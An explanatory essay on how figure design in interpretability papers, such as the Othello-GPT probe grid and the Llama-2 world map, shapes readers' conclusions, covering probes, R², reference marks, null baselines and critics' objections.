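# How figure design in interpretability papers shapes what readers believe models represent

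## How a picture of a model's insides is made

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model computes thousands of numbers for every word at each layer, and most of them mean little on their own. Researchers therefore draw pictures, including maps, heat maps, clusters of coloured dots, circles, galleries of examples, and diagrams of components joined by arrows.

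A picture of a model's insides can combine data from the model with data from other sources. The position of a dot may follow from numbers that the network computed, while the coastline behind it comes from an atlas and the dot's colour from a spreadsheet. Readers who attribute all of this to the network make an error of over-inference, which means concluding more about the model than the data behind the figure support. To notice the error, readers need some knowledge of how such pictures are made and where authors make choices.

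### From game transcripts to dots on a page

A figure in the appendix of *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows the whole process. The researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. The network received only lists of moves such as "A4", with no rules or description of a board, and learned to predict a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether it kept track of the discs.

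The choice of inputs already affects the picture. Li and colleagues got different pictures from a version of their model trained on random games and a version trained on championship games.

Next they recorded what the network computed. A model of this type turns each token (here a move, in ordinary text a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers by adding to them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running list the residual stream. The list at one layer for one input is an activation, which in Othello-GPT has 512 numbers. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so anyone drawing the inside of the network has to pick a layer first.

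Li and colleagues used probes to look for a board in those 512 numbers. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. They trained theirs to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. The researchers supplied the right answers, which a simple program can compute from the moves.

Where the property is a quantity, such as a latitude or a year, the usual tool is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it for a map of the world drawn from Meta's language model Llama-2. Put the activations into a table *A*, one row for each input, and the true values into a table *Y*. The probe is the set of weights *W* that solves

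$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The penalty matters because an activation in Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can easily fit coincidences in its training items.

For the same reason researchers score a probe on held-out data, items that they kept out of its training. The usual score for a quantity is R², the share of its variance that the predictions account for:

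$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and negative values are worse than that. Suppose three held-out cities lie at latitudes 10, 20 and 60, and the probe predicts 15, 25 and 50. The squared errors add up to 150 and the squared distances from the mean to 1,400, so R² is about 0.89. The score is high because the errors are small relative to the wide spread of latitudes, but the predictions are still off by roughly 550 to 1,100 kilometres.

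Authors can plot a probe's predictions directly, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. The Othello figure is less direct because Li and colleagues plotted the probe's weights. They treated each tile's vector of weights as a point. These points have hundreds of dimensions, too many to plot, so they applied a projection, which reduces the dimensions to two or three. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points differ most and discards the rest.

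At this stage they had a scatter of dots, one for each tile. They then joined the dots of neighbouring tiles with lines and labelled two corners, "to make the connection with board geometry clear". Much of the picture's effect comes from these lines. Any 64 dots joined in board order will form some sort of net, flat or crumpled, so only the flatness of the net counts as evidence.

To judge flatness, a reader needs a comparison such as a null figure, which is made by the same steps from a source known to lack the claimed structure. The paper provides one in a column of the Othello figure, which repeats the procedure on a network with random weights. The result is, in the researchers' words, "a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid". The grids from the trained networks are only somewhat clearer. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring tiles,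 which would be present in the games regardless of what the network had learned.

The last step is writing the caption. This one begins "Geometry of probe weights", which literally describes the dots. Gurnee and Tegmark headed their map "Spatial and temporal world models of Llama-2-70b", which includes an interpretation.

| Mark in the Othello figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Positions of the dots | The network's activations, by way of a probe, the authors' labels and a projection |
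| One dot for each tile | The authors, who chose tiles as the thing to predict |
| Lines between neighbouring dots | The authors, from the layout of a real board |
| Labels on two corners | The authors |
| Column for the random network | The same steps applied to untrained weights |

Only the positions of the dots can reflect what the network learned, and even they depend partly on the labels used to train the probe.

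### Decodable, used, organised in this shape

A reader who sees a board-shaped net of dots can form any of three beliefs. The first is that the property shown is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. The second is that the network uses the property, so that changing the corresponding part of the activations would change the output. The third and strongest is that the network's internal organisation has the shape on the page, such as a grid, a globe or a ring. A picture can easily suggest all three when the paper has evidence for only one.

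To show that a property is decodable, a probe must predict it on held-out data better than a sensible baseline. Always guessing "empty" for an Othello tile gives an error rate of about 47%. Linear probes on the trained networks never got below 20%, which is not much better than the 27 to 29% they got on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got down to 1.7% at the seventh layer of the network trained on random games, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on the network with random weights.

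Flexible probes, however, may learn the answers themselves. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. They called the difference selectivity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested probes on a task about the colours of objects, with only about eight colours to choose from. The right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in each of six models. Probes trained on the control labels did as well or better, so without the control the paper would have reported six false findings.

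Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately and that it plays no part in the network's predictions. Researchers can get evidence of use by intervening on the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output for one tile changed, for example from white to black, and then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

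That is strong evidence that the board matters to the predictions, but it doesn't show that every prediction depends on it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that late in a game, the same network often predicts the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board can be decoded.

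Their paper also shows why a claim about shape needs its own evidence. Li and colleagues had concluded from the poor results of their linear probes that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player whose turn it is, so that the labels swap colours at every move. Linear probes trained on the new labels reached more than 99% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. They could then flip a tile by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with 0.10 errors on average against 2.72 without the intervention.

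A drawing of the board made from the nonlinear black-and-white probe would look almost identical to one made from the linear mine-and-yours probe with its labels translated back into colours, because both probes are nearly always right. A reader couldn't tell from either drawing how the network organises the information. To find out, researchers had to think of another possible organisation and compare the two.

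Researchers can test a curve by intervening on the model's activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They constructed the parts of the curve between the averages, so the model's own activations may not follow it there. They then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve, and separately with points along the straight line between two days. The model's output probabilities moved from day to day in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. This result favours the curve over a flat arrangement, and a drawing of a ring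 could not have provided that evidence.

To find out how often all these claims hold together, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested each one separately on two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models, for many combinations of model, layer, concept and preprocessing. They split the claim about shape into two questions, which curve fits best and whether that curve belongs to the concept in question or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a curve for the last digit may only reflect how the model encodes the product of 3 and 7.

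Before any preprocessing, 89% of the combinations were decodable, by a test more lenient than held-out prediction. Of the 1,330 for which Kumar and colleagues could check ownership, 46 passed every test. They call that count conservative because each test has a threshold. But 81% of the curves failed on ownership alone, and hardly any of those were close to the threshold. Interventions changed the output about as often for curves that belonged to their concept (41%) as for curves inherited from another (42%). In this setting, then, evidence that the model uses a direction is almost no help in determining which concept a curve belongs to.

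### What design adds

Four elements of design affect which of these claims a reader takes away. One is the overlay, a result computed from the model and drawn on top of a familiar image or map. (Visualisation research, such as *AnnoSketch* (2026), often uses the word for visual aids layered over a chart.) Heat maps laid over photographs are overlays, and Li and colleagues made an overlay for Othello. They altered each tile's state inside the network, measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell, and coloured the tile on a drawing of the board, from red for a large fall to blue for a small one. The tidy arrangement of the tiles comes from the drawing, and would look the same for a network that encoded nothing about which tiles are adjacent. The researchers also subtracted the board's average from every value, so red marks a larger fall than that average, and the same red on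 two boards may stand for falls of different sizes.

Reference marks are the borders, axis names, colours and labels that authors add from outside knowledge, such as the lines and corner labels in the Othello figure. *AnnoSketch* relays a distinction between external cues, such as arrows and outlines added to a chart, and internal cues, which change the look of marks already there. Internal cues are probably easier to overlook. If authors colour each dot by its true category, readers see groups that the positions alone might not reveal, and they can't tell from the dot itself that its colour came from a list of labels.

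Li and colleagues print a series of boards decoded with probes from successive layers after an intervention. A flipped disc turns back in the next layer, they flip it again, and eventually it stays flipped. These are separate boards on the page, but animated in one place, they would look like a single board changing its state. Yet researchers commonly fit a new probe for every layer, as Nanda and colleagues did, so part of the movement between frames may come from the change of probe. The animation software would add any smooth motion between two layers, since the network computes nothing in between.

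An error display is any mark that shows how far a result misses, or how much it would vary if the work were repeated. Leaving it out is also a design choice, and plots of averages often do. A ring of seven dots, each the average for one day of the week, looks equally crisp whether the individual activations cluster tightly around each dot or scatter widely. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) notes of its own method that averages can lie close to a line even when individual tokens do not. In the Othello paper, Li and colleagues draw a shaded 95% confidence interval around their intervention results but show no margin for the dots in their grid, so a reader cannot tell how far retraining the probes would move each dot.

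## The map of the world drawn from Llama-2

Few pictures in interpretability have reached as many people as the map of the world that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark drew from Llama-2. Gurnee announced it on X on 4 October 2023 as "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". The blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces his announcement and the paper's first abstract. Tegmark added that language models are not "stochastic parrots", a common label for systems that string words together without understanding, because Llama-2 "contains a detailed model of the world, quite literally!" In a newsletter rebuttal, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the paper's audience on X at 1.6 million views and counting.

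Gurnee and Tegmark's announcement included an animation in which coloured dots gather over a map with borders. Their result was solid, but much of what makes the animation look like a map came from them and not from Llama-2.

### What the researchers measured

Gurnee and Tegmark took the names of 39,585 places, including Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica and the Caspian Sea, from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They ran each name through Llama-2 by itself and saved the activation at the last token, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. For every layer, they trained a ridge probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude from that activation. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, each probe has 16,384 weights.

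The paper's opening figure plots the probe's output at layer 50 of the model's 80. The figure's best feature is that every dot is a held-out place, which rules out the crudest explanation of the map, that the probe memorised the coordinates.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe's held-out R² was 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for places in the United States and 0.359 for places in New York City. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, reached 0.926 for the world. Gurnee and Tegmark take the small gain as strong evidence that the activations represent location linearly, "or at the very least" that it is linearly decodable from them. They had expected New York to score lowest because most of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure.

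These scores are easier to judge when converted to errors. The root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true values is √(1 − R²), which is about 30% for the world and 80% for New York. If the longitudes in a worldwide dataset had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an error of 30% would be 21 degrees, although a few very large misses could account for much of it.

The result also held up under several changes. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, it still did reasonably well on that type. But adding ten random tokens before each name lowered the scores more than they had expected.

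### Borders, colours and clouds

The borders in the posted graphic are reference marks that the authors added, as zogwarg, a commenter on a discussion forum, pointed out at the time. The procedure itself produces no lines, because the probe returns only a pair of numbers for each name. Its training labels are also just coordinates, with no coastlines or borders.

Because the map shows borders, the dots only need to fall roughly inside them, and viewers don't have to decide for themselves whether a set of blobs resembles the continents. But the borders also helped critics by making it clear which dots were in the sea, and the dots in the Atlantic soon became the most common complaint about the picture.

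The colours also come from the dataset. In the large world map in the appendix, Gurnee and Tegmark coloured each dot by its true continent. In their map of the United States, they coloured each dot by its true state and enlarged the median prediction for each state. If a probe's predictions for southern Europe and North Africa formed a single overlapping cluster, the two colours would make it look like two neighbouring continents with a fuzzy boundary.

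Readers may also take the density of the dots as information about the model. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the critics who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", wrote that the most striking thing about the graphic was how sparse the data from the Global South are. The sampling explains much of this sparseness. Gurnee and Tegmark used only English Wikipedia and dropped places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 page views over three years. They warn that the resulting dataset is skewed towards the English-speaking world, and that it includes more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. The dots would be just as sparse in rural Africa even if the model could locate every village there.

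Where the dots are dense, a reader can't tell which dot belongs to which place, so a dot for Lyon that lands near Hamburg goes unnoticed. The small scale of a world map also hides errors. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) repeated the exercise on a later Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a probe for positions on a globe. The average error was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres), roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. This figure somewhat understates the model's error, because jacob_drori had first removed about 7,000 places whose country the model couldn't name. On a world map 15 centimetres wide, an error of that size along the equator moves a dot by about three millimetres, which is hard to see among several thousand dots. For the flat map, jacob_drori drew a grey line from each prediction to the true location, which makes each error visible.

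### Why the map appears to unfold

The animation runs from the shallow layers to the deep ones, and zogwarg describes the dots coming together as it plays. Each frame comes from a different probe, and least squares makes such a sequence look like a map unfolding, whatever is going on inside the network. Even so, it is natural to read the animation as showing the model assembling a map.

To see why, take ordinary least squares with an intercept. Let *y* be the true longitude, *ŷ* the prediction and *e* = *y* − *ŷ* the error. At the best fit the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, because any remaining correlation would mean that rescaling the predictions could reduce the error further. The variances therefore add up:

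$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Dividing by Var(*y*) and using the definition of R² gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

The variance of the predictions is R² times the variance of the targets, so the cloud of predicted locations, measured by its standard deviation, is √R² times as wide as the true map. It is half as wide at an R² of 0.25, and at an R² of 0 every dot sits at the average of all the true locations.

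The same algebra gives each region's average position within the cloud. The covariance of *ŷ* and *y* equals Var(*ŷ*), so a straight line fitted to the predictions against the true values has slope R². When R² is 0.25, a region 100 degrees from the average longitude is plotted, on average, only 25 degrees from it. The rest of the cloud's width is scatter around these average positions, with a variance of R²(1 − R²) times that of the targets.

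| R² | Width of the whole cloud (true map = 1) | Share of a region's true distance from the average that remains | Scatter around that position (true map = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.911 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.28 |

As R² rises, the whole cloud of dots spreads out and the regions move apart. Once R² passes one half, the dots within each region also draw closer together. These changes would occur with any pair of quantities, though here they look like a map unfolding. Someone who probed for the price and weight of household goods, layer by layer, would see a chart of prices and weights unfold in the same way.

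These formulas are approximate for Gurnee and Tegmark's figures. The ridge penalty shrinks the probe's weights, so the cloud for the training places is narrower than √R². On held-out places, overfitting adds scatter and lowers R², so the cloud can be wider than the formula predicts. Both effects are probably small compared with the difference between an R² of 0.25 and one of 0.9.

Gurnee and Tegmark plot R² by layer as a line chart, in which the scores climb through the first half of the layers and then level off. The rise is itself a finding, since it means a linear probe can read location from the middle layers much better than from the early ones. But it doesn't follow that the early layers hold a crumpled map which later layers straighten out, because the probe's output would also collapse towards the centre if an early layer held an accurate map buried in noise.

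The early frames are also poor for a more mundane reason. At the start, the activation at the last token reflects only that token, and the model has to bring in the rest of the name through later layers. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that 97% of the names take up more than one token in Pythia, another family of models that Gurnee and Tegmark had tested. Gurnee and Tegmark also rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last word wouldn't give away the state. Before the first layer, the probe therefore receives the same input for every name in the dataset that ends in "County". Some of the apparent map-building must be the model identifying which place the name refers to.

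The choice of probe also affects how sharp the map looks. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, drew maps layer by layer for two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and printed them as separate panels. They trained one set of probes with squared error on latitude and longitude, and another with spherical distance. With squared error, the countries came out as shapeless blobs, and China and Japan ran into each other. With spherical distance, the countries separated, and Chen and colleagues could vaguely make out the borders of the United States and China. They considered the better map "even more conclusive evidence" of a spatial world model. But both maps came from the same activations, so the improvement came from the probe. It shows only that a sharper map can be decoded from the activations.

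### When the probe has never seen the country

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the most serious alternative explanation themselves. Suppose Llama-2 represents only which country a place is in, with one feature that is active for places in France, another for places in Japan, and so on. A probe could multiply the French feature by the latitude and longitude of the middle of France, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. Each place would land at the centre of its country, and the picture would look like a coarse world map. The arrangement of the countries would come entirely from the coordinates that the researchers used to train the probe.

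Testing the probe on held-out places doesn't rule this out, because the training data contain other places from the same countries. So Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the training data and tested the probe on that country. They measured proximity error, which for each tested place is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5. They chose this measure because a miss of 500 kilometres matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

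For the largest model, the average error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, when the country was left out of the probe's training data, but this was still far better than chance. For boroughs of New York City, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random. The increase was much smaller for time. In a parallel test on historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

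In the maps of left-out countries, the probe puts a missing country in roughly the right direction from the centre of the data, but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has learned geographical features, while the probes "are memorizing the transformation from model coordinates to human coordinates". That seems fair, because if the model had only unrelated country features, the probe could not determine the direction of an unseen country. As they admit, though, the model could have features for larger regions that cross national borders. A feature for West Africa, learned from Ghana and Senegal, would lead the probe to place an unseen Ivory Coast in the right direction even if the network contained no coordinates.

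Gurnee and Tegmark also tested how accurate the probe is when it is given only the first principal components of the activations, which mainly separate the different types of place. A plot of the first two components, made without using any coordinates, would therefore probably have shown types of place instead of a map. With a few dozen components, the probe could put places in roughly the right order from west to east and north to south, but it needed many more to get their positions right. They count its success at ordering places with so few components as further evidence that the model represents space. For someone looking at the map, the number of components needed to get positions right is at least as important, because the map shows positions.

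Without using a probe, Chen and colleagues compared distances between activations in their smaller models with real distances for 100 countries. The rank correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, averaged about 0.2. Nearby countries do tend to have similar activations, but the correlation is too weak to give a recognisable map of the world.

### The critics and what the authors can answer

Marcus accepted the numbers but argued that finding something inside a model that correlates with location doesn't mean the model represents location. He also argued that people who knew their geography wouldn't put dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Gurnee and Tegmark answer the first objection with what they call space neurons. They searched Llama-2 for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some whose activity tracks latitude or longitude. Tegmark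 mentioned a "longitude neuron" in his post. Unlike the probe, these neurons weren't trained on coordinates, so they are better evidence that the model itself has learned a direction for latitude or longitude.

A later version of the paper added interventions, all on the smallest Llama-2 model rather than the one in the figure. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the largest increase in loss was 1.97, on the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes there. If they measured loss with natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the right word fell to about a seventh of its original value. In several of the ten worst cases for this neuron, the word to be predicted was "Europe", "Western" or "Southern". For another space neuron,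 most of the worst cases were climate codes and temperatures.

So the model does use these neurons, but it is less clear that it uses them as coordinates. Removing a neuron for "in Europe" or "has a tropical climate" would do the same damage. The lists also contain only the ten passages most affected by removing each neuron, so they don't show how much the neuron matters in an ordinary sentence about a place. Gurnee and Tegmark went further with a time neuron. Fixing its value changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film or book, while doing the same to nine other neurons in the layer did not.

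Chen and colleagues tried to answer the objection that the probe shows only a correlation. They shifted the activations for city names to move the probe's output closer to the true coordinates. This improved the accuracy of both a classifier that reads the country from the model's last layer and the model's own prediction of the country as the next word. Shifting the activations the other way made both worse. This is evidence that later layers respond to whatever direction the probe found. However, a city's true coordinates almost always determine its country, so the shift may just have strengthened the country features.

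Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and Marcus's co-author, proposed a sharper test in an email that Marcus published. He suggested asking the model how far one of the cities that the figure puts in the Atlantic is from a city in the right place. If the model uses the positions in the figure, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis would have bet "very long odds" against that. Gurnee and Tegmark have no result that answers him. They report that such experiments were hard to design because their models struggled with basic questions about spatial relations unless the models could reason in several steps.

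Davis is probably right about the outcome, but the cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence about Llama-2 than he and Marcus suggest. A least-squares probe pulls uncertain places towards the average of the data. North America is the westernmost of the large populated landmasses, so in any worldwide dataset the average lies to its east. If the average longitude were zero and the R² for longitude were 0.911, New York, at 74 degrees west, would move about 6.6 degrees east, or some 550 kilometres out to sea. Shared names would add to the error. For a name like Cambridge, which could be in England or Massachusetts, the guess with the smallest expected squared error lies between the two, in the middle of the ocean. A model could encode that every city is on land, and the probe could still place some in the water. This is a reason not to treat any of the dots, including the correctly placed ones,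 as the model's beliefs.

Davis also objected that longitude on the map runs in a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that it circles back on itself. Two islands on either side of the date line, at 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west, are neighbours, but squared error treats them as 358 degrees apart. Chen and colleagues criticise the usual probes on the same ground. But the straight line comes from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to output a flat longitude, so it would do so even if the model represented the world as a sphere.

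jacob_drori got round the problem by training probes on three coordinates instead of two. With latitude φ and longitude λ, a point on a globe of radius 1 is

$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

and no jump occurs at the date line. These are the probes with the average error of 535 miles, and their output, plotted in three dimensions, looks like a globe. That answers Davis as far as decodability goes. It creates a new difficulty for anyone who wants to believe in the flat map, though, because jacob_drori also drew a flat map from the same model. The activations can't be shaped like both a sheet and a ball. In each case the shape on the page is the shape of the labels, and a probe trained on the stretched coordinates of a Mercator map would most likely return a Mercator map.

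Bender also objected to the term "world model". In a post that zogwarg collected, she wrote that "We can overlay it on a map" is not the same as "world model". Many researchers use the term for something that lets a system predict what will happen if it acts, which an atlas doesn't do. Gurnee and Tegmark mostly agree with her on this point. In a revised version of their paper, they state that their representations of space and time "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". They still disagree with Bender about how much readers should expect from the term when they see it above a picture of the world.

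### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

Some readers liked the picture but doubted the claim. The language researcher Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, called the result a "pretty cool finding and visualization" but said it was not very surprising, given earlier work on the geography in word embeddings. The blogger pat-alt, in *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, found the visualisations intriguing but objected that people with large followings had overblown them. Both had reason to be cautious, since static word embeddings can also yield a rough map, and so can even an untrained network fed with noisy coordinates.

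The paper's wording became more cautious in later versions. The first abstract, reproduced in *Do language models have an internal world model?*, presented the question as whether language models learn superficial statistics or "a coherent model of the data generating process", and concluded that they learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". A revision reported only "preliminary evidence" for a world model, added that "further investigation is needed", and ended with the claim that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". The 2024 version that Barenholtz quotes also softened the question, making the alternative to superficial statistics "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world".

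Gurnee and Tegmark wrote of "preliminary evidence" in the revised abstract, but they still concluded later in the paper that predicting the next token is enough to learn "a literal map of the world", given sufficient data and a large enough model. The caption of the opening figure still called the dots "world models".

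## The same map from simpler sources

A map drawn from Llama-2 is hard to judge without seeing what the same procedure produces from a source that nobody credits with a model of the world. Barenholtz made such maps by rerunning the probes on static word embeddings. An embedding model learns its vectors from which words occur near each other in text. It gives each word one fixed vector, so "Cambridge" has the same vector in a sentence about Harvard as in one about King's College.

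Barenholtz used the places Gurnee and Tegmark had released and kept their split into training and held-out items. His simplest vectors came from GloVe, an embedding model trained on six billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so "Salt Lake City" became the average of three vectors. He also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has vectors for Wikipedia entries as well as for words, so Cambridge in England and Cambridge in Massachusetts have separate vectors. For comparison, he ran two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model in Gurnee and Tegmark's paper.

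| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words of the name averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words of the name averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entry | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

The entry vectors match Pythia on R² and fall about 0.1 short of Llama-2-7B. They have an advantage because Barenholtz specified which Cambridge was meant, while a language model has to infer this from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, like the list of places. He therefore treats them as proof that word associations can be enough to produce most of the probe's score, not as a fair competitor.

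The results depend a good deal on which places are tested. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 100 cities from around the world, probes on static embeddings reached an R² as high as 0.87 for longitude. The same probes failed on elevation, population and income per head, so they can't recover just any property from static vectors.

### The maps side by side

One of the four panels in Barenholtz's figure shows the held-out places at their true locations. The other three show the locations decoded from averaged word vectors, from entry vectors and from Llama-2-7B. He coloured each dot by its true continent, as Gurnee and Tegmark had done. The colours make the panels look more orderly than the positions alone would, but they help all four equally, so the comparison is still fair. Barenholtz says the entry vectors recover "a blurred version of the layout".

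Some of the visible difference comes from least squares, which on average shrinks each region's distance from the average position to R² times its true value. A region 100 degrees of longitude from the average would therefore appear about 66 degrees away in the word-vector panel, 79 in the entry-vector panel and 90 in the Llama-2 panel. In that order, the panels should look much like frames from the animation Gurnee posted, although the animation shows successive layers of one network and the panels come from different sources.

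### A map that knows only countries

A place's country is enough to get most of the score. Barenholtz scored a predictor that is given only each place's true country and guesses the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's. Its map would show 6,690 held-out places as at most 273 points, one for each country or territory, so Marseille and Lille would share a point.

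That map would look odd, but scattering each country's dots at random around its centre, with a realistic spread, would easily make it look convincing. Differences within countries make up only about 3% of the variance in longitude. Random scatter would double the squared error to about 6% of the variance, leaving an R² of 0.94, though all the detail within countries would be invented. Flipping every country from east to west, so that Strasbourg lands near Brest, would double each place's error compared with putting it at the centre, and so quadruple the squared error. The R² would still be 0.88, which is what Llama-2-7B scored for longitude on the same places.

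Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlate weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for its true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. So the spread of dots inside a country, which looks like local detail, makes the map less accurate overall.

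The activations do contain more local geography than the map shows. Barenholtz removed everything linearly predictable from the country label and trained new probes on what was left. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. R² can be this low because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of that, which adds only about 0.01 to R². The original probe probably missed much of this local information because a least-squares fit gains far more from getting the countries right. Static vectors contain some of it too, since the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict.

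The timeline of historical figures has the same weakness. A predictor given only the century of each person's death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding, and no source orders people well within a century. On the full timeline, the entry vectors score 0.80, about the same as Llama-2-7B's 0.82.

### How R² hides distance

If longitudes again have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an R² of 0.9 means a root-mean-square error of about 22 degrees, or roughly 2,500 kilometres at the equator. Yet half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fall within 758 kilometres of the true location, about the distance from London to Geneva.

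The gap arises because squaring the errors gives most of the weight to a few huge misses. If 95 of every 100 places missed by 5 degrees and the other five by 96 degrees, the root-mean-square error would again be 22 degrees. A map that is good for nearly every place but badly wrong for a few could therefore have the same R² as one that is mediocre everywhere.

Pythia and the entry vectors seem to be a real case of this. Their R² values are almost equal, but Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entry vectors. Pythia must therefore make some very bad predictions alongside its many close ones, perhaps for names it links to the wrong place. On a world map 15 centimetres wide, the median error is about 4 millimetres for Pythia and 9 for the entry vectors. Readers could see that difference, but R² doesn't reflect it.

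### Leaving out whole continents

Random held-out places mostly share their countries with training places, so Barenholtz also ran a harder test, training probes on four continents at a time and testing them on the fifth. Every source did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median error in longitude was about 152 degrees, roughly the gap between New York and Delhi.

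The Americas are an unfair test because the probe has to predict longitudes outside the range of its training data. Africa is a fairer test, since the other continents lie on every side of it. Llama-2-7B's median errors there were 19.5 degrees of latitude and 16.9 degrees of longitude, compared with 3 and 8 degrees over all places in a random split.

Gurnee and Tegmark had found that a probe could put an unseen country in roughly the right direction, but that country's neighbours were still in the training data. If the network had one direction for latitude and another for longitude, shared by every place on Earth, a probe trained on four continents should have a good chance of finding them. The failure fits better with a set of regional features. It doesn't rule out shared directions, because the probe could have learned regional features that happen to work for the training continents.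 Larger models might also do better, and Barenholtz tested none above seven billion parameters.

### Why word counts contain a map

Texts about nearby places share vocabulary. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) give the example of Loughborough and Market Harborough, two English towns whose Wikipedia articles both contain "market town" and "Leicester".

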